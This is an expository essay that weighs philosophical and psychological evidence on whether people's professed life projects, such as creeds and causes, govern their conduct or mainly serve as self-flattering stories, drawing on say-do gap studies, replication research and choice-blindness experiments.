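# Do people's professed life projects govern what they do?

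## The question and how it is tested

A life project is a long-term aim or creed that a person says organizes their life, such as a religion, a moral theory or a political cause. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about how far such projects direct what people do. The rival explanation for behavior is drives, which are motives that work without anyone choosing or endorsing them, such as hunger, sexual desire, or the wish for status or safety. Much of the evidence concerns the say-do gap, which is the difference between what people profess or predict about themselves and what observers find them doing.

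In 2010, Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist in California, had a wide gap between his concerns and his conduct. He flew 50,000 miles that year, nearly all for work, while growing more alarmed about global warming. In The World's *How far can we get without flying* (2016), he described himself as "awash in cognitive dissonance", psychologists' term for the discomfort that supposedly comes from holding inconsistent thoughts. In 2011 he worked out his own emissions from his utility bills and published estimates. By his figures, flying made up 75% of the total, though he had assumed that electricity and driving were the main sources. He flew 20,000 miles that year and had stopped by 2012, which set back his career somewhat.

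Kalmus was already alarmed about climate change in 2010, but he misunderstood where his own emissions came from. Someone who saw only his travel receipts for that year would have concluded that his concern was just talk. Two years later, the same person would have said that it governed his life.

### What it means for a project to govern

A project governs a person's conduct if removing or replacing the project, with the person's other circumstances unchanged, would change the conduct. A Catholic's faith governs their fasting if they would eat normally after losing it, but not if they would go on skipping the same meals to stay thin. Governing comes in degrees, and a creed may govern what someone eats without affecting how they travel.

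A correlation between what people profess and what they do can't by itself show that one governs the other. *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,408 academics and found that those who work mainly on climate or sustainability fly more for work than the rest. The corrected figures, in Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* (2020), are two or three flights a year for climate researchers and two for the others. This doesn't show that concern about the climate makes people fly more. More of the climate researchers do fieldwork (65%, against 41% of the others), which accounts for part of the difference. In QS's *We can't live up to our own standards*, Whitmarsh adds that their field has more international meetings. People who flew a lot for leisure also flew a lot for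 work, which may reflect income or habit.

Third factors like these can hide a real effect as easily as they can create a false one. The climate researchers might fly even more if they did not care about the climate. There is some evidence for this, since 29% of them said they had turned down a work trip in the past year because of its carbon emissions, compared with 5% of the others. Causation can also run backwards, from conduct to belief. A person who avoids flying because they hate airports may find the case against aviation unusually convincing.

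### Five sources of a gap

A gap between what people profess and what they do does not always count against the project. The simplest explanation is that the person never held the aim and professes it to win votes, customers or friends. When critics accuse climate advocates of this kind of insincerity, they mention flying most often. *Academic air travel has a limited influence on professional success* (Wynes, Donner and colleagues, 2019) cites a ten-year study of English-language media in which 32% of hypocrisy accusations against climate advocates mentioned flying, more than mentioned driving, diet or luxuries.

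Weakness of will differs because the person does hold the aim. The Greek word for it is *akrasia*, literally a lack of power, and the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* defines it as deficient self-control. Aristotle's akratic person knows that an act is bad but does it anyway out of passion, giving in even to temptations that most people resist. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, had argued that nobody knowingly takes the worse course and that what looks like weakness is ignorance of what is better.

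Some gaps between people's professed projects and their actions come from ignorance about themselves, as Kalmus's did. He also describes a friend who blogged about taking reusable bottles on flights. Refusing disposable bottles saved about 0.04 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a trip to Asia that emitted more than 4,000. The friend's environmentalism governed the choice of bottle but not the decision to fly, which mattered far more. People can also be wrong about their motives, and a pie chart of their emissions can't correct that.

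Sincere aims can also conflict with each other. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist, flies about once a month, often to talk to climate doubters among evangelical Christians, according to WHYY's *Climate scientists try to cut their own carbon footprints*. If the talks change enough minds, the flights serve the cause. For *Flying in the face of environmental concern*, McDonald, Oates and colleagues (2015) interviewed 29 self-described green consumers in Britain and heard about many such conflicts, such as flying to see family on the other side of the world or to do sustainability work for a foreign government. Some interviewees had cut their flying or given it up.

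A trade-off is also the most flattering explanation a person can give, so it needs checking. One interviewee reckoned that recycling, composting and cycling to work had earned a flight every three years. The interviewee may have decided to fly because of this reasoning, or it may be post hoc rationalization, meaning a reason that someone gives for an act but that didn't cause it. An interview can't show which, so McDonald and colleagues treat what they heard as narratives, neither true nor fixed.

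Finally, the gap may come from bad measurement. Whitmarsh and colleagues' accepted manuscript reported about five work flights a year for climate researchers and four for other academics. An amendment to the journal paper lowered those counts to the figures above. Climate researchers still flew more than other academics, but anyone who had used the original numbers to measure hypocrisy had overstated it by roughly a factor of two.

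People should respond differently to changes in their circumstances depending on which of these sources is at work. Insincere people should behave worse when no one is watching. Weak-willed people should do better when temptation is out of reach, and will often help to remove it. Mistaken people should do better with more information, and people torn between two aims should do better with an option that serves both, such as a cheap night train instead of a flight. Real cases mix several sources, and few studies can tell all five apart.

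### Reports, records and random assignment

Most research on life projects relies on people's own reports of what they believe and do. The chief danger is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Voting is a good test case because governments record who voted. In a major American survey, 78% of respondents said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, but an estimated 57% of the voting-age population did. Part of such a gap arises because voters are more likely to take surveys. To isolate misreporting, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, matched respondents in a different 2008 survey to voter files from all fifty states. Most of the excess in that survey came from nonvoters who said they had voted. Forgetting is a poor explanation, since nearly all the interviews took place within two weeks of the election and virtually no actual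 voter claimed to have stayed home. Respondents almost never misreported their race or party, where a false answer would not make them look better.

The people who misreported tended to be educated, partisan and interested in politics, so they had the most reason to think of themselves as voters. If more committed people exaggerate more, surveys will show a link between commitment and conduct even where none exists. Ansolabehere and Hersh found that the usual predictors of voting, such as education and political engagement, explained only a third to a half as much of actual voting as of reported voting.

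Environmentalists may also overstate their good behavior. *Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior* (Koller, Pankowska and Brick, 2023) used a counting method that hides individual answers. One group saw statements about preventing litter mixed with decoys such as "I have a dog", and gave only the number that applied to them. Another group counted the decoys alone, then answered the litter statements one by one. Subtracting the average decoy count from the first group's average gives an estimate of littering habits without anyone in that group revealing their own. Direct questions drew much higher reports of good behavior, and the excess seemed to come from people with a stronger environmentalist identity. Under the anonymous method, that identity no longer predicted behavior at all, according to *Pro-environmental behavior is exaggerated on self-report questionnaires*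 (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023). The study covered only 385 people and one kind of behavior, but it is a reason for caution about every survey in which the same person reports both beliefs and behavior.

Direct observation avoids the problem. Wynes and colleagues went through 18 months of travel forms at the University of British Columbia and sorted 165 academics into "Green" and "Not-green" by the research interests on their web profiles. The two groups did not differ significantly in total emissions from flying, or in the emissions that would have been easiest to avoid, which came from flights of under 312 kilometers, trips with at most one night away, and seats above economy class. This makes it harder to rely on the self-reports of the 29% of climate researchers who said they had skipped a trip. Still, the forms cover only travel through the university, and only eight of the 26 units that the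 researchers approached took part. A research interest in a subject such as forests is also not quite the same as a professed life project.

Observing what people do doesn't establish why they do it. Random assignment is the best way to identify causes. Experimenters choose at random who receives a treatment, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference. Whitmarsh and colleagues randomly assigned 362 researchers to read about the environmental damage from flying, about climate justice, or about how to change a car tire. Both texts on flying produced stronger intentions to fly less than the one on tires. But nobody counted flights afterwards, so the experiment shows only that information changes what people say they will do.

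Researchers also cannot randomly assign life projects. They can assign people to hear a sermon, take a philosophy class or be reminded of their values, and then measure whether their behavior changes. But if a one-hour reminder has no effect, that is little evidence about whether a faith held for forty years affects behavior.

### How large an effect is, and whether to believe it

Studies in this field report their results as effect sizes. The usual measure of a difference between two groups is d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among individuals. Koller and colleagues found d = 0.53, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 70% of the lower group. The measure g is d corrected for small samples. With 20 people in all, the correction lowers it by about 4%.

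Researchers use r to measure the association between two quantities, such as strength of faith and money given to charity. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two quantities have in common, so at r = .10, differences in devoutness would account for 1% of the variance in giving. If half of people are classed as more devout and half as generous, an r of .10 means that 55 in 100 of the more devout are generous, compared with 45 in 100 of the less devout.

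Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think that squaring correlations misleads people into dismissing effects that matter. They argue that even a correlation of .05, which explains very little of any single event, may have consequences before long. Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn that such arguments can become a blanket excuse for all small effects. The effects of a life project could plausibly add up, because it may bear on thousands of choices over decades. But they would have to work in the same direction each time, and they cancel out if a good deed makes a later bad one feel permissible.

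All this assumes that the published effect size is about right, but it is often too high. One reason is publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and many teams each test 20 people per group. Only about one team in ten will get a statistically significant result, which requires an observed d of at least 0.64. If journals publish only those results, every published effect in the right direction will be more than three times the true one, even if no one cheats. A team would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the true effect.

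The remedy is preregistered replication, in which researchers fix the sample, measures and analysis before repeating a study. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues ran high-powered replications of this kind for findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Findings from about half of the papers (49%) replicated. The median r fell from .25 to .10, so the variance shared fell from roughly 6% to 1%. Some decline was to be expected because the teams repeated only positive results.

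Much of the classic work on hypocrisy, dissonance and moral self-image is older than the papers in that project, and many of the classic experiments had only a few dozen participants. A famous experiment of that kind is worth checking against larger replications. If there are none, its reported effect size is probably an overestimate.

### Where the views part

The governance view is that the projects people choose direct much of what they do. The story view is that professed projects mostly explain and advertise conduct that has other causes. The partial view is that projects govern some conduct, under conditions that can be stated.

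The same finding can often suit more than one of them. Alcock, White, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *'Green' on the ground but not in the air*, found that environmental attitudes went with greener habits at home but not with less discretionary flying. A defender of the partial view will say that projects govern where the price is low. A defender of the story view will answer that low-priced conduct is just what one would choose for advertising. To separate the views, one has to take narrower questions:

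- Do people's statements predict their choices once the choices cost them something?
- Do people want to be moral, or to appear so at the lowest price?
- When two commitments conflict, do people work out the conflict, or keep each commitment to its own setting?
- Does religious commitment change everyday behavior, including behavior that no fellow believer will see?
- Do philosophical and political convictions change conduct, or do they mainly change what people say about it?
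- Are those who give up comfort, money or safety for a cause unusual in their motives, or only in their circumstances?
- When a person's words and conduct disagree for years, which of the two shows the real goal?

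## The case that chosen projects direct what people do

Philosophers have written most of the work on the governance view, and they argue mainly from everyday examples and from what it takes to make a choice at all. Their accounts are therefore better at explaining how a project could direct what people do than at showing how often projects do so.

### Reasons to stay alive

When people want something, such as a good dinner tonight, they usually take it for granted that they will be alive to have it. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that some desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to go on living. He called these desires categorical. A ground project, in his terms, is a categorical desire so central to someone's life that it gives that life meaning and propels the person into the future. *The Problem of Rational Final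 Ends*, which sets out this definition, adds that ground projects may be altruistic or call for self-sacrifice, and that they can conflict radically with morality.

Bernard Williams tried in much of his work to explain how moral theorizing can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). That worry presupposes that people have such projects and act from them. In a passage from a collection of extracts titled *Bernard Williams*, he wrote that the concerns that propel a life may be "of a relatively everyday kind". This makes his claim more believable but harder to test. Raising one's children, for example, can be a life project, but people also do it from a motive that nobody has to choose. Even a clear case leaves open how a project that makes life worth living affects what someone does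 on an ordinary day.

### From one decision to ten years of choices

The American philosopher Michael Bratman has the most detailed answer to that question. It starts from the fact that thinking takes time. If an agent compared every available action before each move, the world would change before the agent finished. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes that the agent commit itself to plans, which then limit what it has to think about. The paper uses Bratman's theory to specify how an artificial agent might reason, but the underlying problem is meant to cover humans too.

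Suppose Ruth, aged seventeen, decides to train as a doctor. She had been weighing medicine against engineering, and her decision settles the question, so she stops weighing them unless something unusual happens. Her plan is still partial, since she hasn't chosen a city, a specialty or a way to pay.

Each missing part of the plan is a problem Ruth has to solve by a deadline. She needs chemistry this year, an application next year, and then a loan, a room and a pass in anatomy. Bratman and colleagues call this the demand for means-end coherence. A plan can stay sketchy for a while, but the agent has to fill it in by the time each step comes due. Each step Ruth settles on is itself a smaller plan that needs its own means.

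The plan also filters her options. When she is nineteen, a friend offers her a share in a new business. She turns it down with little thought because it is incompatible with medical school, and never considers whether medicine is the better choice. When two medical schools admit her, she does compare them carefully, because either would fit the plan. The more detailed her plan is, the more options it rules out. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, since one could use a credit card.

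Ruth can also assume in her reasoning that she will qualify, and so borrow against a doctor's salary. And she can adopt what Bratman calls policies, which are intentions for recurring situations. If her policy is never to drink the night before a hospital shift, she doesn't have to decide again every week.

Because the filter needs exceptions, Bratman and colleagues add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a settled plan. If Ruth's father has a stroke, she may weigh medicine against going home, and may still choose medicine. The override has to catch serious changes without reopening plans at every surprise, which would make them useless. Even with a sensible override, the agent will sometimes pass over an option it would have chosen if it had stopped to think, such as the business, where Ruth might have been happier.

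Ten years later, the decision has affected when she gets up, where she lives, what she owes and whom she has met. Most of these would have been different if she had dropped the plan at seventeen, so the project governs her conduct.

People act on chosen projects in much of ordinary life. Students sit through lectures for a degree three years off. Emigrants learn a language, sell their furniture and fill in forms for a country they may never have seen. Couples saving for a house can split the work because each counts on the other to do the rest. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes plans as organizing lives socially as well as over time. Research on the gap between what people say and what they do rarely covers such conduct, because a student who goes to class as she said she would isn't puzzling. Someone who relied only on studies of hypocrisy would therefore probably underestimate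 how much projects direct what people do.

Medicine is an easy case, though, because its requirements are definite enough for Ruth to see at once what is incompatible with it. A resolution to live for justice rules out few particular acts, so by itself it changes almost nothing a person does. On Bratman's account, someone with that aim needs narrower plans, such as a monthly donation or a job in legal aid, before it can have much effect.

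### Principles and the unity of a person

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives commitment a deeper role. She asks what makes someone one person even at a single moment, given that they are a bundle of desires, habits and experiences, and she finds the answer in the need to act. If the two halves of a person's brain sent conflicting signals to the limbs, the person couldn't get anything done. Because a person has only one body to act with, such conflicts have to be resolved.

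Korsgaard points out that when people deliberate between conflicting desires, they see themselves as choosing which one to act on, for reasons, even if the strongest desire in fact wins. Choosing this way requires some principle they accept as their own. (Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, is closely related.) The same argument extends over time, because careers, friendships and family life take years. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead", she writes, reversing the usual order of explanation. She compares a person to a state, which exists only where a group has adopted a way of settling conflicts and making decisions.

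In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) finds in both philosophers a Constitutional Model, in which reason and passion have different jobs and an action comes from the whole person rather than from a force within them. A fasting Catholic's hunger, for example, is something for the Catholic to take into account, and their principle determines whether it counts as a reason to eat. This model challenges the picture of projects and drives as opposing forces, which Korsgaard calls the Combat Model and attributes to Hume.

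Korsgaard's argument supports the governance view less than it may seem to, because it is about how people must think of themselves while choosing. She allows that their strongest desire may in fact determine what they do. A defender of the story view could accept all of this and reply that this way of thinking is the story. Not everyone who takes projects seriously wants a governing principle, either. Williams thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory, and *The Predicament of Temporality* (Bagnoli, 2025) traces his criticisms of Kant to a disagreement about the function of reason.

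### Stories that people act out

J. David Velleman's essay "The Self as Narrator", in *Self to Self* (2020), addresses the story view more directly. It answers Daniel Dennett, who holds that a person's self is a fictional character in an autobiography that the brain makes up. Dennett imagines a robot that produces a running story about someone named Gilbert, in which events appear after they happen to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes a person who looks like you hitting Gilbert with a bat.

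Velleman replies that a robot clever enough to do this could also do the reverse, announcing that it was going into the closet and then going there because it had said so. This would help anyone who later had to find it. Suppose the robot needs batteries from the closet and a professor wants a library book, so one subroutine pushes it toward the closet and another toward the library. If the two are nearly balanced, saying "I'm heading for the library" can tip the robot that way, because its design also inclines it to make its story come true. People do the same when they hover over a dish of candy and say "No, I won't," hoping that saying it will stop them. Velleman calls such a self-description both fictive and true, because the speaker invents it and then makes it accurate.

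He grants that an announcement won't outweigh a much stronger motive, and that a person who declares they are leaving and then stays shows weakness of will. The announcement adds nothing when the person's motives were already sufficient, and it matters most when the person could go either way.

If Velleman is right, a person's account of their life can be a story and still govern what they do. Ruth may first have told people she would be a doctor because it pleased her parents. If she then goes to chemistry partly to live up to what she said, the story is now one cause of what she does. Evidence that someone's account of themselves is invented or flattering therefore doesn't show that it has no effect on their conduct.

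However, people can make their story about themselves match their life by changing either one, and changing the story is much easier. The nonvoters who said in Ansolabehere and Hersh's survey that they had voted changed the story. Velleman's argument establishes that people can change their conduct instead, but not how often they do.

He draws his evidence from psychology. In a 1987 study, more people predicted that they would vote than actually did, but those who predicted it still voted at above-average rates. This could be because likely voters predict correctly, so testing whether the prediction itself affects turnout requires a comparison with similar people who weren't asked. In other experiments, people acted more annoyed or more euphoric when researchers led them to interpret their arousal as annoyance or euphoria, and shy people acted less shyly when they attributed their anxiety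 to something other than shyness. These studies date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and without larger replications they are weak evidence for a theory of how people live.

Self-descriptions can also lead people to act in ways they never chose. The psychologist Prescott Lecky suggested in 1945 that some bright children keep misspelling words because they have come to define themselves as poor spellers. He thought the same wish for consistency keeps a person from stealing. Velleman, who discusses Lecky's work, considers this exaggerated but hopes it is partly right. If it is, conduct that fits a self-image may have little to do with a chosen project.

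### Ideal agents, lucky ones and people without a story

Bratman and Korsgaard may be describing how a well-run mind would work, which may not be how most minds work. Bratman treats the demands on a planner as standards of rationality, so a person who ignores them reasons badly. The review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks on how elaborate these standards are. Williams complained that some moral theories present an impoverished kind of experience as the rational norm, and a critic could say the same of these theories.

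Bratman can answer that people really are short of time. They can't reconsider everything, so something must narrow their options. But habit, imitation and obedience also do that. A better reply is that some long undertakings are hard to explain by habit. Most emigrants emigrate only once and have to work out dozens of unfamiliar steps in the right order. It is hard to see how they would do this without something like a plan.

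Large choices also follow class, family and opportunity. Ruth may have picked medicine because her mother is a surgeon and her school taught chemistry well. Those influences explain why she chose this plan over others, but the plan can still explain why she got up early for ten years. If her parents would have pushed her through medical school whatever she wanted, though, her own project made little difference. Similarly, debt could keep her at the hospital long after she stopped caring about medicine.

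Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, denies that everyone experiences life as a story or that everyone should. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who mostly don't. He considers himself Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. He also doesn't care what he has made of his life. He suspects that theorists of narrative generalize from their own temperament.

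Strawson's evidence is introspection and the writings of people such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf, so it can't show how common Episodic people are. A few would be enough to refute the claim that everyone sees their life as one story, but Velleman doesn't claim that. He thinks people tell many small, disconnected stories, about eating a meal or answering the phone. Strawson dismisses narratives on the scale of making coffee as trivial, and he has a point about life projects, since a theory of why someone heads for the library doesn't yet explain how anyone lives for justice.

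This objection doesn't apply to Bratman's account, because Ruth can carry out a plan without seeing her life as a story. Strawson himself gives an example in a footnote on Joseph Conrad, who, as Ford Madox Ford recalled, regarded a career as something a little sacred. Strawson thinks this attitude didn't come naturally to Conrad, who learned it with effort, much as sailors learn to be neat. If so, a person can acquire long-range discipline without a narrative temperament.

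### What the view predicts

Suppose that every medical school Ruth applies to turns her down, but a good law school offers her a place. If her aim of becoming a doctor governs what she does, she should look for another way into medicine, such as retaking her exams or applying abroad, even if law would bring equal pay and respect. If she mainly wanted status, she should accept the law school's offer and soon have a sincere account of why law suits her. The story view predicts that people's professed aims will follow their opportunities in this way, whereas on the governance view people will often pass up the easier opportunity.

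The views also differ about what happens when someone loses a project. If the project governed what the person did, many unrelated habits should change at around the same time, including how the person spends money and free evenings in private. If it was mainly for show, most of the changes should be where others can see them. The partial view predicts changes in only some areas of life, and its defenders have to say in advance which ones.

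Velleman's version allows a more direct test. Researchers could change how people describe themselves, leave their incentives alone and watch what they do in private. If self-descriptions only explain conduct after the fact, conduct should stay the same. If Velleman is right, it should shift toward the new description, especially among people who were undecided at first.

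## The case that professed projects are mostly stories told about other motives

People who hold the story view mostly accept that someone who professes a life project means it, but they argue that people can be sincere about their motives and still be wrong. They support this with a theory of why people would hold flattering beliefs about themselves, and with experiments in which people confidently give wrong explanations of what they have just done.

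### Why people might deceive themselves

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Animals often gain by deceiving each other, so natural selection favors the ability to spot a liar. That favors liars who believe their own lies, since they don't look nervous and don't have to keep track of two versions of events. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of a man who has shot an innocent person and may find it easier to persuade others that he had good reason if he persuades himself first. By the same logic, a politician who wants power will campaign better if he believes he wants justice.

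There is good evidence for one part of this argument, that having to persuade others changes what people believe. Organizers of debating competitions assign speakers to sides at random. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed debaters for a 2022 paper and found that their beliefs about the relevant facts, and their confidence in their side's case, had shifted toward the side they were assigned. Because the assignment was random, the task of persuading others must have caused the shift. There is less evidence that believing a falsehood then makes someone more persuasive.

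Trivers's idea also creates a difficulty for the story view. If the politician sincerely believes that he lives for justice, the belief ought to affect what he does. Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, offers an answer in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He thinks the mind consists of many specialized systems, or modules, which share only some of their information. In a visual illusion, one line still looks longer than another after the viewer has measured both, because the measurement doesn't reach the system that produces the appearance. Kurzban thinks a person's moral beliefs can be cut off from their conduct in a similar way. He compares the part of the mind that talks to a government's press secretary, who presents policy without making it and sometimes does the job better for not knowing too much. Daniel Batson's coin-flip experiments, in which many people managed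 to look fair while keeping the better task for themselves, fit this account. But people keep appointments, so some information clearly does pass between what they say and what they do, and Kurzban's account needs to specify when that happens.

Jonathan Haidt, an American social psychologist, argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mainly to justify the verdict to others. His best-known evidence comes from students' responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, with no ill effects. Most of the students immediately called the act wrong. They then gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as birth defects, and kept to their verdict even when they had no reasons left.

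That study was small, and Haidt never published it in a journal. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) later got similar reactions, but Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so the reasons they gave may have been their real ones. The evidence is weaker for the related claim that passing disgust makes people judge more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled the experiments and found an effect of about d = 0.11, which nearly disappeared once they corrected for publication bias. Haidt also accepts that other people's arguments can change someone's intuitions. If so, a creed could still direct a person's conduct through their church or party, even if private reflection rarely does.

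Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, and the economist Robin Hanson apply this kind of thinking to institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They take the official purpose of an activity, look for behavior that purpose doesn't explain well, and propose a motive that fits better. Students who pay to learn are pleased when a teacher cancels class, which makes more sense if they are mostly paying for the degree. Donors say they want to help but seldom check what a charity achieves. Simler and Hanson conclude that much giving is a way to display wealth and kindness.

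Many of these mismatches are real, but they don't show what the motive is. Donors may be mistaken about how much charities differ, as Kalmus was about his emissions. The theory is also hard to refute if it can explain every kind of gift. Simler and Hanson suggest that anonymous donors often tell a few close friends. That may be true, but for the theory to be testable, they would need to name a pattern of giving that a wish for display couldn't produce.

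### Wrong reasons, fluently given

The experiments on self-knowledge are less speculative. In one study reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), interviewers in a store asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

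In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the relevant pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer ("Tide" for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide".

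Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their own judgments. Instead, they infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and get it right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The same is true of more serious behavior, such as helping someone in distress. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help when others are present. However the two researchers put the question, participants insisted that the other people had made no difference.

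These studies have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The word study is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a cue raises the share of people who give an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and a mother's detergent may have been the true reason for some of them. The bias in the stocking study may depend on the setting, since later experiments with rows of similar items, such as those of Paul Rodway and colleagues (2012), have often found a preference for the middle one. People could still fail to notice either bias.

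*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and chose the last one, yet not know why it looked best to her. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help people who profess life projects, because a statement like "I do this for God" is a claim about causes.

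Vivid examples of invented reasons come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to control epilepsy. In these patients, each half receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he answered without hesitating that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, although his speaking hemisphere had not received the image of the snow. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the interpreter.

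Researchers have studied only a few split-brain patients closely, so nobody can run a large replication. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two who could report objects anywhere in the visual field by speech or with either hand, which complicates the textbook picture of two separate minds. The invented reason is still striking, but surgery had cut that patient's left hemisphere off from the information it needed. The case shows that a person can explain an action without knowing its cause, but it is weak evidence of how often people with intact brains do so.

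### Defending choices one never made

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, of Lund University in Sweden, got similar explanations from ordinary people. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2005, 120 students looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected one instead. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the students caught only 13% of the switches at once and voiced suspicions about roughly another 10% later. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

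*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick survey in which some moral statements were reversed after people had marked how far they agreed. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently against the position they had taken moments earlier. Counting everyone who missed at least one can make people sound more oblivious than they were. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 72% of participants missed at least one of three altered answers, even though participants corrected 61% of the altered answers overall.

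How often people object also depends on the trick. According to *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered political answers in an experiment with a doctored paper survey and 41% in another whose procedure was less like a magic trick. One possible reason is that people don't expect marks on paper to change. A mark in their own handwriting is fairly good evidence that they support a policy, so accepting the altered answer may reflect trust in paper as much as ignorance of their own views.

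False answers can nonetheless change what people think. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people's views moved toward the false answers they had accepted as their own. The change was still there a week later and was larger in those who had argued for the false answer. Voting intentions may be harder to change. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reproduced choice blindness in Argentina but not the change in voting intentions that the Lund group had seen in Sweden.

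Teams outside Lund have also found choice blindness in other kinds of choice, including financial ones. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) reports that only 20–35% of participants in earlier studies detected the switch. Researchers now dispute whether the rest really fail to notice. In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the computer later showed each of them the wrong one eight times. Only ten objected at the first switch, but 31 identified it afterwards, when the researchers revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Another ten never objected to any switch, yet they identified nearly seven of the eight on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at switched pictures, whether or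 not they objected.

People who say nothing about a switch may therefore still have noticed it, so the early figures probably overstate choice blindness. Some of the effect is real, however. When the same researchers used faces, as in the original study, people later identified only 43% of the switches. Gabriel, Johansson and Hall (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, report that the effect remains when people know to look for it. Widened pupils can't show whether people noticed a switch, since a person might react to a mismatch without becoming aware of it. In Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. And eight of the ten who never objected to the wrong photographs said they had given reasons for choosing them. They knew what they had chosen but defended something else because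 the situation seemed to call for it.

### From stockings to a life

A defender of the story view can argue from these experiments to life projects in four steps:

1. People often misreport what caused their choices in experiments.
2. They do so fluently, so neither they nor their listeners can tell a wrong account from a right one by how it sounds.
3. People explain their long-term projects in the same way that they explain these choices.
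4. Their accounts of those projects are therefore unreliable too, and the real causes probably lie elsewhere.

The experiments support the first two steps, at least where the real cause is hard to notice. The third is much less secure. In many of the laboratory choices, people had little preference between the options. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people objected more often when they had been confident of their choice and, with faces, when the two differed more in attractiveness. Ruth, the future doctor, would notice if someone asked why she had chosen engineering.

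The hidden influences in the experiments also affected small choices. Position affected which pair of stockings a shopper preferred, but not whether she needed stockings. Similarly, good weather on the day of a visit could decide which medical school Ruth picks, and she might be wrong about why she picked it. Her plan would still explain why she was visiting medical schools. People could misreport the causes of many of their decisions and still be right about the project that led to them.

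Nisbett and Wilson's theory can support either side. They expect accurate reports when a cause is noticeable and plausible, and a plan that someone has discussed for ten years is both. But "I wanted to help patients" is also the first explanation anyone would think of for becoming a doctor, so Ruth would probably give it whether or not it was true. She may have forgotten what she thought at seventeen, she has had years to polish the story, and she has more to lose than a shopper does by giving an unflattering explanation. Her account could therefore be less accurate than a typical participant's explanation in a laboratory study.

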